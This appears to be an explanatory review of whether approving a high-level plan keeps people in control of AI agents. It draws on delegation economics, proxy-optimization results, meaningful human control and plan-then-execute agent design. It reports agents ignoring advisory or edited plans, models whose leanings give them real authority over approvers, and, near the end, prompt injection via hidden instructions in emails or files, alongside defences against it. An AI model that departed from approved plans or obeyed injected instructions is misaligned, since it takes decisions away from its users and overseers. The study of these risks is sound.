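# Does setting the high-level plan keep humans in control when AI fills in the details?

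## What it means to set the plan and leave the details to AI

People who delegate work to an AI system often decide only the high-level plan. They state a goal or approve a list of steps, and the system writes the code, buys the ticket or drafts the letter. This saves them from thinking about every choice, but it also means the system makes some choices they never see.

A *plan*, or outline, is the goal, steps and constraints that a person sets or approves before the AI system does the work. A *detail* is any choice the plan leaves open. A detail in this sense can be large or small, and it can matter more than anything in the plan.

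Suppose a landlord wants to tell tenants about a rent rise and gives an AI system five lines:

1. The rent goes up by 6 per cent from 1 March.
2. Explain why.
3. Mention the planned work on the heating.
4. Ask tenants to reply.
5. Thank them.

Many different letters fit this outline.

| Left open | One letter | Another letter |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Brisk and formal | Warm and apologetic |
| Reasons given | The landlord's costs have risen | Similar flats nearby cost more |
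| Deadline | None | 14 days, after which silence counts as agreement |
| What it promises | "We hope to replace the boiler" | "We will replace the boiler by June" |
| What it omits | Any word on how to dispute the rise | Any word on help for tenants who cannot pay |

Some open choices are trivial for almost any landlord, such as whether to write "Dear tenants" or "Dear residents", or whether to use three paragraphs or four, but others matter. Adding "by June" turns a hope into a commitment that tenants can hold the landlord to. If the letter treats silence as agreement, a tenant who was away for a fortnight may end up in a dispute. An AI system without the landlord's accounts cannot determine why the rent is rising, so any reason it supplies is a guess that the landlord signs. Omissions are probably the hardest to catch on a read-through, because nothing in the text shows what is missing.

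Whether the letter's tone matters depends on who is sending it. A company with four hundred flats may not mind whether it is brisk or warm, but a landlord who lives downstairs from the tenants probably does. A *consequential detail* is therefore one that changes the result in a way the person would care about if they knew of it. This includes details the person never notices, because a landlord who overlooks the June promise has still made it.

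### Code, purchases and prose

Software development has the most formal version of this arrangement. A coding agent is an AI system that reads and changes a program's files by itself, and several now have a "plan mode". According to Anthropic's documentation, its agent Claude Code explores the files in this mode and writes a plan, and in most sessions it cannot edit the source until the user approves. The user can send the plan back, approve it and review each edit, or approve it and switch to an "auto mode" that runs without routine permission prompts. In auto mode, a second model blocks actions that go beyond the request, and the software nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Anthropic recommends auto mode for tasks where the user trusts "the general direction", but not as a replacement for reviewing sensitive operations.

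Training material from Anthropic includes a sample plan for a web page where customers check the status of a claim. The stated reason for reviewing work at the planning stage is that changing course still only means editing a document. The plan lists the files to change, three steps of work, one risk and the tests that will count as proof. The risk is that the claims system accepts only 50 requests a second, so the page must store recent answers. But the plan doesn't limit how old a stored answer may be, so whoever or whatever writes the code will decide whether a customer could see yesterday's status.

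Such gaps are partly deliberate. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) describe a plan mode they built for Microsoft Excel. They instructed the agent to limit each plan to seven one-sentence steps, without low-level implementation details, so that users could easily read and edit it. A longer plan would specify more details, but fewer people would read it. If a user skips one of the agent's questions, the agent makes any assumption it needs and shows it in the plan.

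AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a technical specification for payments by AI agents, has two modes. With "Human Present", the user sees the exact checkout and approves it. With "Human Not Present", the user approves a set of constraints, and the shopping agent then assembles a purchase and approves it on the user's behalf. The merchant must check the purchase against every constraint that covers it, and the companies that handle the payment check it against the constraints that apply to them. These checks protect the user only on what the constraints cover, so someone who sets a maximum price and a travel date could still end up with a nonrefundable ticket.

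Plans constrain the details least in writing, since an outline for prose rarely comes with any way to check the result. To preserve the writer's agency, *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026) proposes that an AI system ask questions while the writer's ideas are still abstract, and shift towards execution, such as writing a first draft, once the writer has a full outline. But the landlord has a full outline, and it leaves everything in the table above undecided.

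### Control and the feeling of control

From here on, *control* means the degree to which the consequential features of a result depend on what the person wants. One way to test for it is to imagine two landlords who send the same five lines, though one would be happy to promise a boiler by June and the other wants to promise nothing. If both get the letter with the promise, that feature depends on neither landlord's wishes, and the first landlord got a good letter by luck. The 6 per cent does depend on the landlord's wishes, because a landlord who wanted 4 would have written 4 and the letter would have used that figure.

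The details can depend on what the landlord wants even when the plan doesn't cover them. The system may have the landlord's earlier letters to go by, it may ask, or the landlord may read the draft and delete the promise. All of these give the landlord control, although the last works only if the landlord notices the promise.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that much of the writing on "loss of control" to AI never establishes what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They exclude goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, and success by chance alone, such as winning the lottery. They also allow for vague or unstated goals, which for the landlord could include staying on good terms with the tenants.

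*Felt control* is how much control a person reports having. Psychologists have long distinguished it from actual control. Skinner's *A guide to constructs of control* (1996) organised more than 100 terms from the field around distinctions such as that between objective and subjective control. *Perceived Control in Multiple Option Scenarios* (Cramer, Nickels and DeBlock, 2023) shows how much the two can differ. The researchers told students that a dull task would last either 2 or 20 minutes, depending on which letter they picked from a set. In some sets all the letters were the same, so the choice made no difference, and the students had counted the letters themselves. Students with two identical letters mostly saw this and rated their control at 3 per cent on average if asked before picking and 13 per cent if asked after. Students with four identical letters rated it at 22 and 26 per cent,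 not far below the 25 to 31 per cent that students reported when their four letters differed. Across all 496 students, the correlation between actual and reported control was only 0.14.

In that experiment, people had "actual control" if their choice made a difference. Cramer and colleagues give the example of a child who picks one of two closed hands. The child has control if only one hand holds a candy, but not if both do. Control over a letter to tenants has to include being able to steer towards the outcome you want. The child can't do that, and neither could the students, who didn't know which letter stood for the short task. The experiment also relied on a single question about a task without AI, so it gives no estimate of the gap in AI-assisted work. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a user's report of feeling in control as a measurement of control.

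People can prefer a tool even when they feel less in control using it. In a user study from *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026), eleven of twelve participants preferred the version in which AI composed the editing controls, yet participants reported significantly lower felt control with it. They could adjust, reject or remove what the AI proposed, but one explanation in the paper is that they had less influence over how the proposals were formed.

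The right to approve gives the landlord formal authority over every word of the letter, because the landlord can refuse to sign it. But the landlord may still lack real authority, the effective power to decide what the letter says.

### Meaningful human control

The gap between approving and controlling has a longer history in the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Critics demanded "meaningful human control" over these weapons. Wood (2026), in *Ethics and Information Technology*, credits the phrase to Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, who wanted such control over each attack. But McCoy, Burkell and colleagues (2019), in *On Meaningful Human Control in High-Stakes Machine-Human Partnerships*, found it in an article from 2001. The phrase has since spread to medicine, driverless cars and AI in general.

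The word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" was there to rule out empty forms of involvement, such as a person pressing a button by reflex when a light goes on. It has been much less clear which forms of involvement qualify. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, observed that policy-makers and designers had no detailed theory of the phrase and so could not derive rules from it. McCoy and colleagues found no consensus definition a year later, and Wood makes the same complaint about the works that argue hardest for the idea. The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now prefers "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which seems no easier to apply.

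Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to fill the gap with two conditions. The *tracing* condition requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person who properly understands it. The *tracking* condition, which matters more here, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons, so that the system would have acted differently if those reasons had been different. They adapt this condition from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if they would not have believed it if it were false.

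Their example of failure is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It gave good results, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, an AI system that writes every rent letter in an apologetic tone satisfies a landlord who wants an apology, but it would have written the same letter for one who didn't.

However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the reasons of designers and legislators as well as the user's. If a developer has built its system to tell tenants how to dispute a rent rise, the letter tracks the developer's reasons rather than the landlord's. Their condition can therefore be met even when the landlord has no control in the sense defined above.

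Wood thinks that tracking is too strict a requirement for control. If someone sets a thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, forgetting that a visiting colleague will fall ill in a cool room, the thermostat does not respond to that fact but remains under its owner's control. For Wood, control depends on the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, rather than the "firing loop", in which the machine carries them out. Users of an anti-tank weapon that cannot tell tanks from bulldozers can therefore exercise control by keeping it away from farmland and building sites, or by sending it out only at night, even though nobody can intervene after launch. Wood adds that users must know the system well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. McCoy and colleagues, by contrast, describe meaningful human control as a concept meant to go beyond "merely setting initial parameters and providing no ongoing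 control".

### Two hypotheses

That disagreement carries over to the landlord. One hypothesis is that the plan is enough, because people put what they care about into it and the details are just means of carrying it out. Chin and colleagues give this some support by arguing that control exists at different levels, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it higher up. For example, a delivery company sets the routes and schedules and leaves the driving to the driver. McCoy and colleagues add that some decisions are too trivial to justify human involvement. On this view, the landlord controls the letter by fixing the amount and the date, and can add a sixth line for anything else that matters.

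The opposing hypothesis is that the details settle much of what matters. The best argument for it is that people often do not know what they want until they see a version of it. Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, writes that a creator's reasons may emerge, change or fall away during the work, so no initial idea can contain them all. An image generator asked for a cat in boots will produce one, but its default style may determine most of what the picture looks like. The landlord has the same difficulty with the sixth line, because it may not occur to anyone to forbid a promise about the boiler until a draft contains one. Chin and colleagues' example of the delivery company supports both hypotheses, since the company keeps control only if the drivers' own goals fit the company's.

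Cao thinks people can delegate work to AI without losing control. For example, someone who cannot paint can leave the execution to AI and still supply the judgment. Cao sees a loss of control only when people hand over the judgment too. On this view, whether humans stay in control depends mainly on how many details call for judgment and whether people can tell in advance which ones do.

One test of whether the plan was enough is to give it to several AI systems, or to one system several times, and show the person all the results. The plan was enough if the person doesn't mind the differences, or could have listed beforehand everything they object to. If the results differ in what they promise, cost or conclude, and the person objects on seeing this, the details decided a good deal. Agreement between the results proves less than it seems to, because a system could promise a boiler by June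 every time and still ignore what the landlord wants. A sharper test is to have people who want different things submit the same plan, and see whether their results differ to match. People's willingness to spend time or money on a change is better evidence than what they say afterwards they would have preferred, since a landlord shown versions in two tones will pick one without necessarily having cared.

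Each hypothesis may hold for different kinds of task. The evidence comes from theories of delegation, the design and auditing of planning agents, benchmarks with incomplete instructions, experiments with people, repeated data analyses, usage records and case reports.

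## What theories of delegation predict

Economists have studied problems much like the landlord's for decades. A *principal* hands work to an *agent* who knows more about it or cares about different things, and economists ask who ends up deciding. Most of this theory concerns bosses, contractors and shareholders. Its agents have careers and private interests, which an AI system drafting a letter presumably lacks, so not all of the arguments apply unchanged to AI.

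### Approval without knowledge

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a principal and an agent who can carry out one of several projects, or none. At first, neither can tell the projects apart. The principal investigates and, with probability E, learns what every project is worth, and otherwise learns nothing. The agent does the same with probability e. Each can raise their own probability of learning by putting in more effort. Some projects are bad enough that neither would pick a project without knowing what it is worth.

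If the principal learns the facts, the principal's favourite project goes ahead. If only the agent learns them, the agent proposes its own favourite and the principal accepts, because the proposal is better on average than doing nothing. If neither learns them, no project goes ahead. The agent therefore settles the choice, and so has real authority, with probability (1 − E)e, where E and e are the probabilities that the principal and the agent learn the facts. The principal keeps formal authority throughout, because it could refuse any proposal.

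Suppose a busy manager has a 10 per cent chance of understanding the options and an AI system has a 90 per cent chance. The manager then decides 10 per cent of the time. The system has real authority 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9), and in the remaining 9 per cent neither understands the options well enough to act.

The manager may lose little by this. Let B be the principal's gain from their own favourite project, and αB their average gain from the agent's favourite. The agent gains b from its own favourite and βb on average from the principal's. Aghion and Tirole call α and β "congruence parameters", and both lie between 0 and 1. The expected payoffs are:

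- Principal: EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of the principal's effort
- Agent: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − the cost of the agent's effort

The manager in the example gets 0.83B before subtracting the cost of effort if α is 0.9, but only 0.26B if α is 0.2, even though the system decides equally often in both cases. For an AI system, α can be low even if the system has no private interest, because it may have misread the request or its developer may have trained it to favour some options.

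Control requires congruence (α) to stay high when the principal's wishes change. High congruence alone is not enough, because a landlord who happens to want the boiler promise gets it by luck.

The model implies that a sensible person will check an AI system less as it becomes more capable. The principal gains (1 − αe)B from each unit increase in their own probability of being informed. If α is 0.9 and e rises from 0.3 to 0.9 as the agent improves, that gain falls from 0.73B to 0.19B. The system's real authority therefore grows both because it knows more and because the person knows less.

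Overload and hurry have a similar effect. A principal with many agents has less attention for each. In Aghion and Tirole's model of urgency, the principal can keep investigating a proposal but loses income while waiting. Ignoring interest, the principal approves without investigating if α/(1 − α) is at least the initial rate of discovering the facts multiplied by the project's useful life. If α is 0.8 and the initial rate is one discovery an hour, the principal approves any project with a useful life of four hours or less without investigating it.

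In firms, a boss who is too busy to interfere loses some control but can still gain overall, because subordinates work harder when they are unlikely to be overruled. A coding agent's effort presumably doesn't depend on whether someone is likely to review its code. If so, a person who supervises ten agents loses control in the same way but gets no extra effort from them.

A principal who knows little can still keep some control. Aghion and Tirole note that if one of the projects would be harmful, an uninformed principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent supplies evidence that the proposed project is not the harmful one. This works only if the principal can verify the evidence. The landlord could refuse to sign until the system lists every commitment in the letter, then check the list against the text. Aghion and Tirole also describe "contingent delegation", where the agent acts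 without prior approval and the principal can reverse the decision at some loss. The principal then steps in only when more than that loss is at stake. Contingent delegation is a poor fit for anything irreversible, such as a letter the tenants have already read.

The model is hard to test by counting approvals. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often principals overrule agents, but add that an agent who expects a refusal may never make the proposal. If people rarely reject an AI's plans, it could be because they have real authority and the system proposes what it predicts they will accept, or because they don't know enough to object.

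A letter also contains many choices, and E differs between them. The landlord knows all about the 6 per cent but may not know there is a choice to make about the boiler. In a version of their model with several decisions, Aghion and Tirole find that the principal should delegate the ones that matter little to the principal or on which the agent can be trusted. That advice is reasonable if the principal can list the decisions in advance, which the landlord may not be able to do.

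### Gaps in the instructions

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the goals that designers give AI systems with contracts, which economists and lawyers have long known to be incomplete. Nobody can foresee every circumstance, and drafting terms for unlikely ones may cost more than it saves. Some conditions are impossible to describe clearly or to verify. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they will know more later. Even a contract to "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200" omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call the same failure in AI "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

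People manage with incomplete contracts because custom and courts supply much of what the contracts leave out. In an example that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow from earlier work on AI safety, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward doesn't depend on vases. A human worker on the same terms walks round the vase, because the contract has an implied term against breaking things. A worker who ignores that term may lose the job, feel ashamed or have to pay for the vase. The employer knows this when hiring, and can therefore keep the contract short.

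Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that AI systems will need some way to consult these outside norms. The robot in their example had only its reward as a source of values. A current language model has learned from so much human writing that it would probably go round the vase, which weakens the example. But they also describe cases that are harder to settle by common sense. The boxes may hold medical equipment that patients need urgently, or the vase may be sacred to those patients. The boiler is a more ordinary case of this kind, because an AI can tell from general norms that the letter should be polite, but not whether this landlord intends to replace a boiler by June.

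The sanctions don't carry over well to AI systems either. A system that makes the promise pays no damages, and its developer may never hear of it. After the letter has gone out, a court may have to work out what it means for the tenants, but the court is unlikely to supply the terms missing from the landlord's five-line instructions to the system.

Economists also address gaps in a contract by giving someone the right to decide what it leaves open. In the theory that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield summarise, that right should go to the party whose decisions on those matters most affect the joint result. With an AI system, it tends to go to whoever acts first, which is the system unless it stops to ask.

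In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose that AI agents learn to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to question. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from organisation theory for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. In current AI systems, they argue, this zone covers nearly everything that doesn't trigger a safety rule. When work passes through several agents, a small misreading can therefore go unchallenged from one to the next. Under their proposal, an agent could check the boiler promise with the landlord, though an agent that asked about every gap would leave the landlord doing the work.

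Adding a line to the plan can also make the outcome worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite an analysis by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which paying teachers by their pupils' test scores draws effort away from goals that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. A fixed salary may then be better than pay based on test scores.

### When the goal leaves something out

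Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more extreme version of this. In their model, a person wants more of each of L attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a machine a goal based on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and the machine maximizes that goal. Each attribute has a minimum value.

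If the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could still score higher by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise a mentioned one, so it would not have settled. For the same reason, an agent told only to find the cheapest possible flight will give up any amount of comfort to save a penny.

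Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can end up worse off by an arbitrarily large amount if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must eventually lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, the lowest value an omitted attribute can take must be low enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that ranks posts. Its designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose no amount can fall below zero, and the site starts with about 7.1 each of diversity and well-being and no revenue or engagement, for a total of 14.1. Optimising only for revenue and engagement raises the total at first, to a peak of 20 when all four amounts are 5. Further optimisation brings it back down to 14.1, with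 no diversity or well-being left. In their own simulation, the total eventually fell below its starting point whichever two attributes the goal included.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth accepts the result about floors but objects to the conditions for harm. In one example, a person values happiness plus beauty, but a machine maximises happiness alone and leaves them with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. That is a clear loss for someone who started with 3 of each, but a slight gain for someone who started with 2 of each. The conditions also exclude any scale of value that has a lower limit, although a narrow goal can do damage on such a scale too. Neth proposes a simpler condition: at least one omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present. For example, if it would be better for a landlord to send no letter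 than one with the worst promise the system might make, the plan should cover promises.

A goal that includes everything a person cares about can still lead to bad outcomes if it weighs those things wrongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study such goals in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In one example, an AI system buys ingredients for a restaurant and values both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction. Suppose the owner counts satisfaction double, the system counts meals double, and the budget allows ten units in total. The system spends all ten on meals, which the owner values at 10, when ten units of satisfaction would have been worth 20. Cross and colleagues prove that if some efficient outcome (one that cannot improve on one attribute without losing on another) is bad for the person, then some goal of this kind leads to an outcome at least as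 bad. They do not estimate how likely a system is to end up with such a goal.

All these results assume that the system pursues its goal as far as it can. An ordinary plan has steps and constraints, and a drafting assistant can stop once it has covered the landlord's five points. The theorem is more relevant where the goal is to get as much or as little of something as possible, or where an agent keeps working until its code passes a set of tests. This is why "under £200" is safer than "as cheap as possible", even though both leave out comfort.

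Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out when updating the goal helps. If the system may waste resources, the only policy that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off at once. If it sacrifices attributes the goal omits only to improve those the goal mentions, the person can write a goal that includes the attributes that currently give the most value per unit of resource. Small improvements in this goal are real improvements, but the person must revise it before the system has moved too far, so the system must change things slowly compared with the time people take to react. An agent that finishes the job overnight doesn't meet that condition, whatever its plan. If the system also leaves everything outside the current goal untouched, and each goal pairs the attributes with the highest and lowest marginal value, repeated updates lead to the best possible state.

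Neth points out that all this requires the person to measure every attribute and its value, and someone who could do that would hardly need a simplified goal. Neth's weaker alternative is to stop when things start getting worse and then try another goal, which only requires the person to tell whether things are getting better or worse. But the landlord may not be able to tell, since a letter with an unwanted promise can look better than the previous draft.

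### How much of the result the plan explains

Another approach is to measure how much of the difference between good and bad results comes from the choice of plan. Let V be the value of a result to the person. The plan explains a share of the variance in V equal to Var(E[V | plan]) / Var(V), where E[V | plan] is the average value under a given plan. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and all results in a row are equally likely.

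| | Plan A | Plan B | Share explained by plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 9, 7, 3 or 1 | 7, 5, 1 or −1 | 1/11 |
| Two worst results excluded | 9 or 7 | 7 or 5 | 1/2 |

In the first row, plan A averages 5 and plan B averages 3. Each average is 1 away from the overall average of 4, so the variance between plans is 1. Within each plan, the results lie 4, 2, 2 and 4 away from the plan's average, which gives a variance of 10. The plan therefore explains 1/11 of the total variance, and the details account for the rest. In the second row, the averages are 8 and 6, still 2 apart, so the variance between plans is still 1. The variance within each plan has dropped to 1, so the plan now explains half of the total.

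Choosing plan A over plan B adds 2 points in either row, while settling the constraint adds 3 under either plan. Someone with time to settle only one gains more by settling the constraint, if they know which constraint it is.

The share of variance that the plan explains depends on which plans are considered. Adding a bad plan C that yields −1, −3, −7 or −9 to the first row would raise the share from 9 to 65 per cent, without making the details under A or B matter any less. The share can also mislead about control. Suppose the system always picks the worst details, so that plan A yields 1 and plan B yields −1. The plan then explains all of the variance, but the person gets 4 points less than with random details.

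Over a hundred tasks under plan A, independent random details yield a total of about 500, give or take 30 or so, because good and bad luck mostly cancel, while the biased system yields 100. Asking for a second draft and keeping the better one raises the average random result under plan A from 5 to 6.75, but it doesn't help against a bias that affects both drafts. A person who knows about a bias can often correct it with one line in the plan, but nobody can predict which random detail will go wrong.

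*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) found consistent leanings in several small language models. Park gave them 20 business dilemmas, such as whether to halt food production when contamination was within legal limits but rising, and sampled 50 answers to each. One option in each dilemma fitted values that developers train for, such as safety or honesty. Llama chose this option 49 per cent of the time on average without that training and 89 per cent with it. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it every time. When Park added a financial crisis, shareholder pressure or competition to the prompt, GPT-5 mini changed its majority answer in 15 of 60 cases and Claude in 1.

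Many managers would also want to halt production, so a leaning toward halting may often suit them. Park's prompts described pressures but didn't state what the manager had decided, so the results don't show that a model would ignore an explicit line in a plan. They do cast doubt on the idea that a model's choices about unstated details average out. Park argues that a system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers approve everything.

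### The case for control at the planning stage

Holmström's work on delegation, which began in the 1970s, explains why setting limits for an agent can work better than either giving full instructions or letting the agent decide freely. Suppose the right amount for the principal to spend on a repair is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1,000, and only the agent finds out how much. The agent always wants to spend £250 more than that. If the principal fixes the budget at £500, the typical error (the root mean square) is £289. If the agent decides freely, it is £250. If the agent decides freely up to a cap of £750, it falls to £204. The agent can still use what it knows when the right amount is below £500, and above that the cap brings spending closer to the right amount.

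The best cap is looser when the agent's bias is smaller. If the agent wants only £100 too much, the best cap is £900. But the principal has to know roughly which way the agent is biased and limit the right thing.

Armies that practise *mission command* work in a similar way. A commander tells subordinates the purpose of an operation and the limits on it, and leaves the method to them because they can see things on the ground that headquarters cannot. This relies on shared training and doctrine, and on officers knowing their commander well enough to guess what he or she would want when the order doesn't cover the situation. An AI system with years of a landlord's letters may be able to guess almost as well, but one that has received five lines from a stranger has much less information to guess from.

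Michael Santoro, writing for the Modern War Institute, goes further and argues that in combat, humans should exercise control mainly at the design stage. For example, intelligence may have linked a threat to a white van, and a white van that then appears could hold explosives or a family. Any policy must trade missed threats against civilian deaths. Santoro thinks commanders should set this balance in advance, through doctrine and rules of engagement, because a soldier under stress will not set it consistently. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong rather than approve each decision. Santoro answers the objection that every battle is new by saying that tired humans also struggle with new situations.

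Santoro offers no data for this argument, which depends on the operator knowing no more than the system. The landlord knows more, including whether there is money for a boiler. Santoro also accepts that human oversight can work as a backstop where errors are visible, decisions are reversible and delay is tolerable. Until the landlord sends the draft letter, it can still be changed and delay is tolerable, and its errors are visible if the landlord reads it carefully. Santoro's case for controlling weapons at the design stage is therefore also a reason for the landlord to read the letter before sending it.

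Military lawyers disagree about whether setting the plan counts as being in control. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside a pilot, who would be "essentially calling plays", in the words of a former Air Force secretary. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, points out that whether this pilot is in "the loop" depends on where one draws its boundary. A former NATO secretary general considers a person who only gives the initial order to be out of the loop. DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to drop the phrase, adopt a standard of meaningful human control, and ask how much control people retain at each stage from development to use.

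People could also choose among plans without writing any. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services and objects to picturing it as a single mind with its own goals. Some of these services could draft competing plans, others could criticise them, and people could pick one. If one plan included a promise about the boiler and another didn't, comparing them might show the landlord that there was a choice to make. But an uninformed person choosing among plans is in much the same position as Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal. If all the drafts come from systems with the same leaning, or all stop at the same level of detail, the person can choose only on the points where the drafts differ.

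The anthropologist Lucy Suchman doubted that plans determine action. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she describes someone about to canoe through rapids. They may plan a route between the rocks beforehand, but once in the water they have to respond to the current with whatever skills they have. Suchman saw the plan as a resource that puts the canoeist in a good position to use those skills.

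Suchman's canoeist both plans and paddles. A person who delegates to an AI system makes the plan but leaves the execution to the system, so they can apply their own judgment to what happens along the way only if the system reports back. Suchman's view also makes strict obedience to a plan a doubtful measure of control. A canoeist who steers around an unexpected rock departs from the plan, but presumably in a way that anyone who approved it would want.

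## What a plan fixes in an AI agent, and how closely agents follow it

Suchman's canoeist chooses a route beforehand, then relies on skill to get past the rocks. AI researchers built the same two levels of decision into software agents long before language models could write plans. Their mathematics shows how much a high-level choice depends on what happens at the lower level.

### Options

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In the basic version it picks one small action at a time, such as moving a joint. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, let the agent also pick longer courses of action, which they called *options*. An option has three parts:

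- **Initiation set:** the situations in which the agent may start the option.
- **Policy:** the probability of each small action in each situation.
- **Termination condition:** the probability, in each situation, that the option stops there.

One of their examples is an option for opening a door. The agent can start it only where there is a door. The option's policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and the option ends once the door is open. A high-level policy then picks the next option. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), the high-level policy also makes no further choice until the current option stops.

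This means that a high-level choice has no fixed worth of its own. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, write the value of choosing option o in situation s as

q(s, o) = Σ π(a | s, o) × q(s, o, a)

where the sum runs over the small actions a. The term π(a | s, o) is the probability that the option's policy takes action a, and q(s, o, a) is the value of taking it and carrying on from there.

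Suppose a traveller can stay with a friend, which is worth 5, or book a hotel, where a refundable room is worth 8 and a nonrefundable one is worth 2. If the booking policy picks the refundable room nine times in ten, booking a hotel is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4, so the traveller should book. If the policy picks the refundable room only one time in ten, booking is worth 2.6, so the traveller should stay with the friend.

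A software agent can handle this dependence if it has a model of each option that predicts the reward along the way and where the option will end. Sutton and colleagues show that if these models are correct, the plan will achieve the value the agent calculated for it. A person approving an AI system's plan usually has one sentence describing each step, and has to guess how the system will carry that step out.

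Working only with ready-made options can also prevent an agent from achieving some results. Sutton and colleagues simulated a building with four rooms and gave the agent options for walking to each room's exits. When the goal was a doorway, the agent used these options to find the best route after two rounds of calculation. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the agent could reach it only by chance until the researchers also let it plan with single steps. Klissarov and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a robot's door-opening skill fails on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle.

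Still, they see a benefit for human oversight. People can make little sense of the forces at a robot's joints, but they can follow steps such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor", and correct the robot at that level. The argument for reviewing an AI system's plan is much the same.

The agent can also interrupt an option before finishing it. At each small step, it compares the value of continuing the current option with the value of choosing again, and switches if choosing again is worth more. Sutton and colleagues prove that an agent that does this performs at least as well as one that finishes every option. But this requires a check at every step, and someone who approves a plan and comes back at the end has chosen not to make those checks.

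### From a request to tool calls

Language agents make their high-level choices in words. The model only produces text, so it needs a harness to act. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines a harness as the software layer that surrounds a model with tools, memory, permission boundaries, execution loops and feedback. In a *plan-then-execute agent*, the harness has the model write a plan first and then carry it out.

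Suppose the landlord tells such an agent to pay the heating engineer's latest invoice and let her know. The work might go as follows:

1. **Request.** The harness gives the model the landlord's message and a list of tools, including one that searches email and one that makes payments.
2. **Plan.** The model writes the steps it intends to take.
3. **Approval.** The landlord accepts, edits or rejects the plan. Some agents skip this stage.
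4. **Tool call.** The model names a tool and supplies its *arguments*, the values that the tool needs, such as an amount and an account number. The harness checks that the call is permitted and runs it.
5. **Observation.** The harness adds the result, such as the text of the invoice, to what the model reads next.
6. **Replanning.** Some agents can now revise the remaining steps. Others keep to the original plan.

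The last three stages repeat until the work is done.

This loop may do nothing to make the agent follow an approved plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that received the plan as part of the model's instructions, with nothing in the harness to enforce it. The paper calls such a plan "advisory". The plan may also lose influence during a run as file contents and error messages accumulate after it. Sometimes the agent works from the wrong version of the plan. In *Models ignore manual plan edits*, a user of the code editor Cursor complained that the agent disregarded changes to a plan, and a reply on the company's forum confirmed a known problem with passing such edits on to the agent.

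### Fixed calls and open arguments

Other harnesses do enforce the plan, by allowing only the tool calls it lists, in the order it lists them. The landlord's plan might then look like this:

| Tool call | What the plan fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Search email | That the agent searches before it pays | Which words it searches for |
| Read a file | That it reads one invoice | Which invoice, if the engineer sent two |
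| Make a payment | That it pays once | Whom it pays, how much and when |
| Send an email | That it writes afterwards | What the message says |

Programmers call the sequence of calls the *control flow*. An agent can follow this control flow exactly and still pay the wrong invoice. The landlord could prevent that by writing "pay £480 to the account I used last time", but would first have to find the invoice, which is part of the work they wanted to delegate. Plans often leave arguments unspecified because nobody knows them until an earlier step has run.

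Security researchers have studied this gap closely because of *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent will read. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that current models can reliably resist such instructions. They want the system around the model to make it impossible for untrusted text to trigger a harmful action, and they describe six ways to design such a system.

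In plan-then-execute, the agent lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, so nothing it reads later can add a call. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide for developers, recommends checking the plan against security rules before any tools run, then keeping it unchanged while they run.

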